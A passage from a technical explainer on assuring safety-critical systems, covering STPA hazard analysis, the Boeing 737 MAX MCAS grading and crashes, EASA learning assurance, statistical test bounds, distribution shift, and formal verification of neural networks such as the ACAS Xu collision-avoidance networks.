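|---|---|---|
| **The developer knows of it** | Keep checking that it stays safe | Change the design or restrict the ODD |
| **The developer does not know of it** | No action possible until somebody finds it | Search through road tests, simulation and incident reports |

The plywood scenario is an unknown hazard until someone, such as a test driver, sees the car fail to slow down. Once the hazard is known, the developer can add similar pictures to the training data or make the car stop for any solid object in its path, whatever the label. If tests show that the change works, the scenario counts as known and safe. Restricting the ODD would be less practical here than it is for snowy roads, because the company can't control where plywood appears.

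A child stepping out from a line of cars outside a school, as in Santa Monica, is a well-known hazard. Developers can't list the hazards they don't know about, but they can estimate how often they will meet new ones. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new type is n₁/N, where N is the number of events so far and n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a test fleet has logged 10,000 awkward encounters, including 200 types that occurred once each, about 2 per cent of the next encounters should be of new types. This holds only if future roads resemble past ones, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be.

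### Starting from the command

In a power grid, many programs and people give commands that affect one another, and a harmful command can result even when each of them works properly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits such systems because it examines commands instead of individual parts. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram showing what each person or program controls and what feedback it receives. For each command, they look for circumstances in which giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be unsafe.

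The small grid described earlier had three lines, each with a capacity of 100 megawatts, which together carried 200 megawatts of hydro power to a city. Suppose the control room can disconnect line 1, for example to repair it.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Line 1 has sagged into a tree and starts a fire |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances | Line 2 is already out, so line 3 has to carry 200 megawatts, twice its limit |
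| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The control room disconnects line 1 before it reduces hydro output to 100 megawatts; if line 2 then fails, line 3 is overloaded |
| Its effect lasts too long or ends too soon | Line 1 stays out into the evening, when the gas plant cannot meet the rest of the demand |

Analysts then ask why each of these might happen. For example, a frozen data link might leave the display showing line 2 in service when it is out, so an operator disconnects line 1. Line 3 then overloads, even though the circuit breaker worked and the operator followed the procedure. A possible remedy is to require the control program to refuse the command unless measurements less than ten seconds old show that the remaining lines can carry the load and withstand the loss of another line. This requirement must not apply to the protective relays, which have to disconnect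 a line that is starting a fire even if doing so harms the rest of the grid.

STPA works whether the command comes from a person, conventional software or a learned component. However, it produces no probabilities, so a team can't compare its results with a limit like one in a billion or use them to decide which of 300 unsafe commands to fix first. It also misses any danger that the analysts don't think of.

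### How Boeing graded MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software with no learned component. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured this angle, called the angle of attack. If the sensor read above a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still read high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

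Much of the public information about the grading comes from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Boeing first assessed the hazard in a simulator in 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and graded an unintended activation as major in normal flight. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. It kept the grade, reasoning that high speed was the worst case and that the limit there had hardly changed. Boeing says pilots tried the full low-speed command in the simulator and rated it minor, but KNKT concluded that the simulations never reached 2.5 degrees.

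The larger limit made the pilots' reaction time matter more. Boeing, following FAA guidance, assumed the pilots would take three seconds to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in that time, so it would have reached its original limit of 0.6 degrees in about 2.2 seconds, before the pilots were expected to respond. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser for more than nine seconds. Two uncorrected activations were enough to push it to its full nose-down position.

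Boeing also assumed that the pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, hold the nose up with the control column and promptly use trim to remove the force on it. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it. The tests therefore left out the other effects of a false high reading, which include airspeed and altitude alerts and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because the pilots would trim out each activation.

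Because the hazard was graded only major, Boeing did not have to do a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis, which would probably have shown that one bad sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly. It also didn't have to use both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS used only one. One sensor looked reliable enough for a major hazard. Boeing reported 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million hours of 737 flight, or about one per 10 million hours, and the limit for a major hazard is a hundred times higher. If the hazard had been graded catastrophic, the sensor's failure rate would have been a hundred times over the limit, and the rule against single failures would have excluded the design whatever the rate.

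### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement angle-of-attack sensor, misaligned by about 21 degrees, had set off MCAS. The same thing had happened to a different crew on the aircraft's previous flight. The manuals did not mention MCAS, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out and the FAA had agreed, so that crew had to work out for themselves that two cutout switches would stop the stabilizer's movement. This took them 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations, and they then landed safely.

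On flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, faster than Boeing had assumed. Pulling back normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had disabled that interruption while MCAS was acting. The stabiliser kept moving for ten seconds before he trimmed. MCAS then activated more than 20 more times. Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer trimmed too little. The force on the column passed 100 pounds, though the regulations allow at most 75. KNKT criticised the crew's coordination and the airline's maintenance as well as the design.

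Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Shortly after take-off, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right one. The FAA had already directed pilots to use the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that this crew did. But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. The data are consistent with the switches being back on about half a minute before impact, when MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again, five seconds after the pilots' last trim input.

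On both flights MCAS largely did what Boeing required. It responded to a high sensor reading, moved the stabiliser and acted again after five seconds. One exception was a separate alert meant to warn pilots that the two sensors disagreed. It worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air's aircraft didn't have. Better verification could have caught that fault, but it would not have corrected requirements that relied on one sensor reading and on pilots retrimming within seconds.

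### What the reviews concluded

KNKT concluded that MCAS was not fail-safe and that grading the hazard as major had led to an inadequate design. The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses, and it recommended that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond. In 2002, the FAA's own joint study with industry had already reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

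JATR, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign civil aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. The panel found that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, and that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment as the design changed. Its chair, Christopher Hart, warned that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety", particularly as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways.

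The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated commands as the second. Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Two sensors frozen at the same false angle, as on the A321, could presumably still trigger MCAS, but it would give only one nose-down command, which the pilots could overcome by pulling back. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended the agency's rules to standardise how manufacturers assess aircraft systems, including flight controls.

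## Evidence about a component that was trained

MCAS followed written rules, so investigators could trace each nose-down command to the rule that produced it and ask who had written that rule and why. Engineers and regulators are still working out what evidence can replace such rules in a neural network.

### What coverage reveals about ordinary code

Under DO-178C, manufacturers trace code through three layers of requirements. System requirements describe what the software is for, high-level requirements describe what it must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw explain in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) that level D software may need evidence only for the high-level requirements, while software at level C or above needs evidence for every layer.

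Suppose a high-level requirement is to warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The low-level requirement might be to sound a horn if the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is below 800 feet or the flaps are set for landing. Testers write tests from the requirement, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the horn, although its three conditions have eight combinations.

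| Test | Gear | Below 800 feet | Flaps set for landing | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | Yes | No | Sounds |
| 2 | Down | Yes | No | Silent |
| 3 | Up | No | No | Silent |
| 4 | Up | No | Yes | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, 1 and 3 only in the height, and 3 and 4 only in the flaps. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the horn would stay silent in test 1 and the tester would find the mistake. If no test has run a piece of code, somebody forgot a test, forgot a requirement or added something nobody asked for.

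The program that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop that repeats the same arithmetic for each layer. Processing a single photograph of a runway executes nearly every line of it, and code coverage would be just as high with any other photograph or with random weights. Some researchers have counted active neurons instead of lines of code, but Luettig and colleagues report that this doesn't cover behaviour in the way that code coverage does for conventional software.

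Engineers can trace a requirement, such as finding the runway in 98 per cent of images, to a set of images and a way of scoring the answers, but not to the network's weights. The data in effect replace the low-level requirements, and nobody can tell from the data what the trained network will do. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, concluded that existing standards were not adequate for certifying safety-critical AI.

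### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement "learning assurance". In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network will perform well enough on data it was not trained on. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA draws a W because the developer verifies the network twice, first after training and again after moving it to the computer that will run it on the aircraft.

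Suppose a company has a camera system that finds the runway and shows pilots whether they are lined up with it. The company starts by defining the operational design domain (ODD), which includes the distances, heights and angles from which the system must work, the light and weather, and camera properties such as brightness and blur. The limits can depend on one another. For example, the company might accept poorer visibility only when the aircraft is close to the runway.

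The company also has to specify how accurate the images and labels must be, record where each image came from and check that the collection represents the ODD. One method that EASA suggests is to divide each parameter into bands and count the images in every combination of bands. Five parameters with ten bands each give 100,000 combinations, and ten parameters give 10 billion, far more than any company could photograph. Even if images covered every combination, a runway might have an unusual background that none of the parameters describes. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every background, and expects the assessment to need a good deal of expert judgment.

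The company then divides the images into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare candidate networks, and the test set for the final measurement. "Validation" here has a narrower meaning than checking that requirements are right. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two. But two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the company could meet this condition while scattering the frames of one landing across all three sets. The network would then score well on images almost the same as those it had already seen. Reserving all the images from some airports for the test set would be safer.

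During training, the company records how the error falls and repeats the process with different settings until the network performs well enough on the validation set. It then freezes the weights. EASA's guidance does not allow a network that keeps learning in service, since its behaviour could drift from what the company tested.

To verify the trained network, the company measures its errors on the test set. It also tests the network on images with small disturbances such as sensor noise, images from the edges of the ODD and outside it, and images designed to mislead. If the results are poor, the engineers may collect more data or change the settings and train again. They may then need a new test set, because each change they make in response to the old one fits the network a little more closely to those images.

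Implementation can change the network too. The computer on an aircraft is usually smaller than the one used for training, so engineers may round a weight of 0.73816 to 0.74 to save memory and time. Together, many such changes can switch the network's answer on a borderline image from "runway" to "no runway". EASA wants the company to assess any such change as part of the learning process rather than as an installation detail.

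Finally, the company repeats the test-set measurements on the network as installed, explains any differences, and tests the whole system with its real camera. Many networks run on graphics processors, whose parts can delay one another in ways that are hard to predict. EASA says existing hardware guidance does not account for this.

Luettig and colleagues tried this process on ADIMA, a small system that identifies the type of lamp connected to an aircraft's lighting circuit. They met key objectives but had no reliable method for showing that their data reflected the whole ODD, and asked "how much is enough?" They also found that the list of objectives was almost as long for level D as for level A, which makes simple, low-risk uses expensive to approve. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools and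 methods a developer should use to meet the objectives. A developer can therefore follow every step of the W and still not know whether a regulator will accept the evidence.

### Levels of authority and the state of the rules

EASA grades AI applications by how much they decide and do without a person.

| EASA level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments the person's abilities | Makes every decision and takes every action |
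| 1B | Helps to choose decisions and actions | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2A | Cooperates, and can select and carry out actions | Oversees everything and can override it |
| 2B | Collaborates, and can select and carry out actions | Oversees everything and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Not involved |

EASA (2026) presented a newer scheme to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. The scheme adds a Level 0 for automation that gathers or analyses information without any link to a decision.

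These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. The runway camera would be Level 1 because pilots make the decisions, but its design assurance level would be high if a wrong picture could lead them to fly into the ground. EASA said in the concept paper that it would at first accept components trained on labelled examples only up to design assurance level C, and those trained on unlabelled data only at level D. Aircraft designers can sometimes meet a higher level by combining two independent parts of a lower level, but EASA does not allow this inside a learned component for now. Two networks trained on similar pictures could easily fail on the same picture.

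The concept paper is guidance, and the rules based on it are unfinished. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics and covers Levels 1 and 2, as Aviación al Día reported. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to AVweb. A second proposal, planned for 2026 but also unpublished by September, is meant to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. It has a lot to cover, since EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists regulations ranging from airworthiness to air traffic controllers' licences. EASA (2026) has also issued a draft of the next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments on it until 12 August.

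The detailed industry standard, which SAE and EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to networks that train on labelled data, stop learning before they enter service and need no more than level C. PilotEye, the traffic-detecting camera whose developer sought approval at level C, would be at that level C limit. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

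The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The agency distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes once it is in service, from "learning" AI, which does, and recommends an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses. The roadmap sets no requirements. Luettig and colleagues describe the FAA's method as bottom-up, because the agency works with applicants on real projects before writing guidance. The FAA has also supported a framework that lets applicants propose their own evidence for three properties: the intended behaviour is what people want, the system does what was intended, and any part of it that nobody required does no unacceptable harm. The third property is hard to show for a neural network, because engineers can't tell which weights nobody required.

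Carmakers can work from ISO/PAS 8800, issued in December 2024, which extends the standards for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and for harm without a malfunction (ISO 21448) to AI components in road vehicles. It covers testing, safety requirements for the component and its data, and the argument that the result is safe enough. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard, but must later convert it to a full standard or withdraw it. Following ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

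### How much a test set can prove

Someone who has followed all these steps still needs to know how often the network will be wrong in service. EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between the error rate during development and the rate in operation. One such bound uses only the training data and the flexibility of the network:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns this type of model could fit. For a large network, d is typically at least as big as the number of weights. If d is 1 million, n is 10 million images and δ is 1 per cent, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 1 point would take more than 120 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks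 unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data, and says that they can use a large, separate test set instead.

The flexibility of the network then no longer matters. If the test cases are independent and come from the same conditions as the real ones, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the measured error rate and the true one:

gap ≤ √[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

With 10,000 test cases and 99 per cent confidence, this is √(5.3 / 20,000), or about 0.016. If the runway camera gets 200 of the 10,000 images wrong, its measured error rate is 2 per cent, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.6 per cent. Making the range ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many images.

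Hoeffding's inequality gives a needlessly high bound on the error rate when errors are very rare. If the network makes no mistakes in n cases, a direct calculation gives 99 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below about 4.6/n. For 10,000 cases, this bound is about one in 2,200.

Aviation's limits are far stricter. They are set per flight hour, not per image, so this calculation assumes for simplicity that the network has one independent chance per hour to cause a failure. Demonstrating the limit for a major failure, one in 100,000 hours, would then take 460,000 test cases without a fault. The limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion hours, would take 4.6 billion. For conventional software, regulators accept rigorous development in place of a failure rate, but a network's developers have to rely much more on measured performance. Luettig and colleagues say that how to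 calculate a reliability figure for a learned component, which engineers could use in a fault tree, is an open research question.

The bound also weakens if engineers use the test results to choose the network. If they test 20 versions on the same 10,000 images and keep the best, the gap grows from 1.6 to 2.0 points. The bound covers only the average error rate. If 100 of the 10,000 images show fog, the error rate in fog is known only to within 16 points, which is too imprecise to be much help to a pilot landing in fog.

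Aviation has accepted small samples before. Luettig and colleagues explain that European rules for approaches in low visibility let a manufacturer either fly 30 approaches and record the deviations, or fly at least 46 successful ones without recording them. Forty-six successes in a row show, with 90 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 5 per cent of approaches fail. Thirty recorded deviations can reveal more, because wind and instrument errors usually cause deviations whose sizes follow a smooth curve, which engineers can extend to estimate rare large deviations. A network's errors may not follow such a curve. The network might place the runway correctly in 9,999 images and then mistake a canal for it, with nothing in the earlier results to suggest this could happen.

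### When the world differs from the training data

All these calculations assume that the test data resemble what the system will meet in service. When the two differ, engineers call it distribution shift. It can happen inside the ODD as well as outside it. For example, a car approved for rain may have been trained mostly on light rain, so a cloudburst is within its ODD but unlike most of its training data. The shift can also develop slowly after a well-designed system enters service. Luettig and colleagues compare this to hardware failure, which also happens by chance over time, except that here the surroundings may change while the machine stays the same.

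In the small grid described earlier, three identical lines carried hydro power to the city. Suppose a team trains a network to estimate the total hydro output from the flow on line 1, using records from days when all three lines were working. The best estimate is three times the flow. When a storm takes out line 2, an output of 200 megawatts sends 100 megawatts along line 1 instead of 67, and the network estimates 300. Its test results could have been excellent, because the test records also came from days when all three lines were working. The team can prevent this error by adding the state of the circuit breakers to the inputs and training on cases with a line missing. The team can't do the same for changes it hasn't foreseen, such as a data centre that alters how demand responds to temperature.

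A network's confidence is a poor warning that its answer is wrong. Many classifiers compute a score s for each possible answer and convert it to a percentage by dividing eˢ by the sum of eˢ over all the answers. The percentages therefore always add up to 100, even if none of the answers is right. Suppose a network can recognise only red, green and blue lamps, and somebody connects a motor. If the scores are 8, 2 and 1, the network reports a red lamp with 99.7 per cent confidence.

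ADIMA deals with this problem by checking the input before classifying it. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the electrical measurements into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. It was trained on known lamps, so it should reconstruct their measurements well and those of other devices badly. The system rejects any input with a large reconstruction error. The check matters because Luettig and colleagues graded the use of the wrong device as potentially catastrophic, since it could start a fire.

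Other checks measure the distance between an input and the training examples, or test whether parameters such as brightness are within the ODD. None of them can catch every input it should reject without also raising false alarms. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the check wrongly rejects one in a hundred, it will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Engineers can require several rejections in a row before the check raises an alarm, but this delays the response to a real problem. They also have to decide how monitors and fallback controllers should respond to a rejection.

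### Deliberate interference

People can also create misleading inputs on purpose, for example by altering a road sign or sending false measurements to a control room. A network combines thousands of input values, so many small changes that a person would hardly notice can together change its output. Random dirt on a sign rarely produces such a combination, but an attacker can search for one. The 1.6-point bound does not cover these attacks because it applies only to cases drawn at random.

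Developers can do the same search themselves before release. EASA suggests using optimisation programs to look for inputs that make the network fail, then adding those inputs to the training data. This makes the network more resistant to similar changes, but not necessarily to different ones.

A second source of information is often a better defence, provided that nobody can easily alter both. A car can compare a speed-limit sign with its stored map. If the sign seems to allow 80 km/h outside a school where the map gives 30, the car can keep to 30 and report the disagreement. Some disagreements are legitimate because of roadworks. Choosing the lower speed is usually safe in those cases, but a car that suddenly slows to 30 on a motorway creates a new danger.

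Grid operators can use physics as the second source. If two lines bring 60 and 40 megawatts into a substation that has no other lines, its customers must be using about 100 megawatts. If the reading for the first line changes to 70 while the readings for the second line and the customers stay the same, at least one of the three is wrong. Control rooms already run programs called state estimators, which find the set of flows that best fits all the measurements and flag readings that don't fit. They catch faulty meters as well as tampering. They can miss false readings that are consistent with one another, so operators also need to authenticate messages from meters and protect enough meters that an attacker can't change a whole consistent set of readings.

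Someone can also interfere before training by inserting misleading examples into the data, which is known as data poisoning. Records of where each example came from and who changed it help developers find such examples and retrain without them. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard published in January 2026, addresses poisoning among other risks. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the standard's 13 principles, which cover design through retirement and apply to neural networks in any industry. The first edition of ARP6983 does not cover security, which EUROCAE plans to address in a separate report.

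A search for misleading inputs can show that a network is vulnerable, but an unsuccessful search doesn't show that it is safe, because the search may have missed a harmful input. Ruling out harmful inputs throughout a given range requires a mathematical proof.

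## Proving properties of neural networks

A proof about a neural network covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody has tested. Like other verification results, it has the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ". Here φ is usually a range for each input, and ψ is an inequality about the outputs, such as the score for "brake" being higher than the score for "coast". A program called a verifier searches for an input that satisfies φ but violates ψ. If it finds one, engineers can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. The property is proved if the verifier establishes that no such input exists, but it may run out of time before reaching either result.

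### A proof by hand

In the small grid described earlier, hydro power may supply at most 200 megawatts of the city's demand, and a gas plant produces the rest. Suppose a team trains a tiny network to choose the gas plant's output g from the city's demand x. It has two units of the max(0, …) kind, which are called ReLUs (rectified linear units):

h₁ = max(0, x − 195)

h₂ = max(0, x − 276)

g = h₁ − h₂

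The team wants to prove that hydro output, x − g, stays at or below 200 megawatts whenever demand is between 180 and 280.

The method that needs the least computation passes the whole range of x through the network one step at a time. Since x − 195 lies between −15 and 85, h₁ lies between 0 and 85. Since x − 276 lies between −96 and 4, h₂ lies between 0 and 4. So g is between −4 and 85, and hydro output is between 180 − 85 = 95 and 280 + 4 = 284. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove anything useful. The upper bound of 284 combines a demand of 280 with a gas output of −4. The network never produces that gas output, but the method allows it because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent when both depend on x.

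One remedy is to cut the input range into slices. For demand between 230 and 231, h₁ is between 35 and 36 and h₂ is zero, so hydro output is between 194 and 196. A hundred one-megawatt slices are enough to prove the requirement. But five inputs cut equally finely would give 10 billion combinations of slices to check.

The other remedy is to branch on the state of each ReLU, which is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula.

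| h₁ | h₂ | Demand | Gas output | Hydro output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 180 to 195 | 0 | 180 to 195 |
| On | Off | 195 to 276 | Demand − 195 | 195 |
| On | On | 276 to 280 | 81 | 195 to 199 |
| Off | On | Impossible | | |

Hydro output therefore never exceeds 199 megawatts, and the requirement holds for every demand in the range. It fails at a demand of 300 megawatts, not far outside the range, where the network still orders 81 megawatts of gas and leaves 219 for hydro.

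### Why exact methods become expensive

Two units have four combinations of on and off, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good verifier can rule out most of them in bulk, as with the impossible row above, but not always. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can compute "or". A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all of these puzzles quickly, which no known method can do.

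Many researchers hand the branching to a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a switch s that is 0 or 1. If the unit's input u lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four inequalities describe its output h:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, h ≤ U × s, h ≤ u − L × (1 − s)

When s is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal u. When s is 0, the first and third force h to be zero. The solver can then maximise any linear quantity, so it returns the worst case, not just a yes or no. For the small grid it would return 199. The solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but the answer too pessimistic, and then fixes switches one by one until the answer is exact. A unit whose input can't change sign needs no switch. There are more such units when a proof covers a narrower range of network inputs,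 so solving time depends on that range as well as on the size of the network.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance design for unmanned aircraft, stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics. Researchers compressed an early version of the table into 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds as inputs. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network has 300 ReLUs and scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

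The design had already been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks whose inputs vary continuously. Their verifier, Reluplex, delays splitting units into on and off cases for as long as it can. It lets some units temporarily violate the rule h = max(0, u), repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The team checked ten properties.

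| Property (simplified) | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays under a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Refuted for 35; proved for 1 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder just ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
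| 4. Slower intruder just ahead, moving away: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
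| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, narrower case: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The counterexamples to property 2 arose because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice. The team judged this acceptable, so the mistake was in the requirement. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement between a network and the table, which simulations had also shown. The team planned to retrain the network.

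Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. For one input, it took 6 seconds to prove that they couldn't, and four hours when the changes could be ten times as large.

### Whether the aircraft stay apart

Property 3 shows that a proof about one output may do little to ensure safety. It covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, when the two aircraft are approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second, and a three-degree turn would hardly change that, so the network's advice is right but too late. Operators want the aircraft to stay apart, which depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft moves in between. Researchers call this a closed-loop question.

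In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to determine whether the networks could allow a near-collision at any of the speeds and angles they were meant to handle. They made the generous assumptions that sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every command instantly and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They started with every possible near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet apart with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time to find which earlier positions could have led there. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which kept the number of cases finite and let them simply run the networks instead of reasoning about individual ReLUs.

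They divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups, and the search usually needed less than a minute to find one that the aircraft could reach from a safe starting distance. The same encounters also ended in near-collisions on the original networks, without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder coming from behind, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

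Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the top of its permitted range of 100 to 1,200. The proof took 32 minutes. When they used the original networks, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second. Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so a few may be hard for any system to avoid. The study didn't run the same search on the lookup table, so it can't show how many failures came from the compression. Even so, these networks steered an aircraft into danger under ideal conditions after passing most of the Reluplex checks.

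### How far the tools have come

Developers of verifiers compare them at an annual competition. They must fix their tools' settings before the final questions are public, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the 2026 edition involved 13 tools and 3,618 questions about 553 networks. It allowed six hours for 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, an average of less than two minutes each. Reluplex had needed 50 hours for a single proof, although time limits are only a rough guide to progress because a tool may fail to answer. The largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

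The winner, α,β-CROWN, passes bounds through the network much like the first method above, but it also tracks how each unit depends on the inputs, so it would account for h₁ and h₂ sharing the same x. It branches only where the bounds are still too loose, and uses graphics processors to handle many branches at once. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

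Engineers also need a reason to trust the verifier. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wrote most of the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one, which discourages guessing. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can't penalise a false claim of proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. For an aircraft or a grid, it would be safer if the verifier wrote out its proof so that a small, separate program could check each step.

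Rounding can affect the reliability of even a correct verifier's results, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds each result. In earlier editions of the verification competition, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny margin, so two tools could be marked correct when one had proved a property and the other had refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly. A case very close to the boundary can still give a different result on another computer, so engineers should leave a margin between what they prove and what they need.

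### Networks that imitate the dispatch program

Grid operators solve the dispatch problem repeatedly, and a network trained to imitate the solutions can be about a hundred times faster. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated how badly such networks could violate generator and line limits. They trained networks for seven standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Each network had 150 ReLUs and predicted what each generator should produce from the demand at each bus, which could range from 60 to 100 per cent of its maximum.

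On new examples, the average error was below 1 per cent of the generators' range. The team then compared the worst violation among 100,000 examples with the worst that a mixed-integer program could find anywhere in the input range. All figures are in megawatts, averaged over five trained networks.

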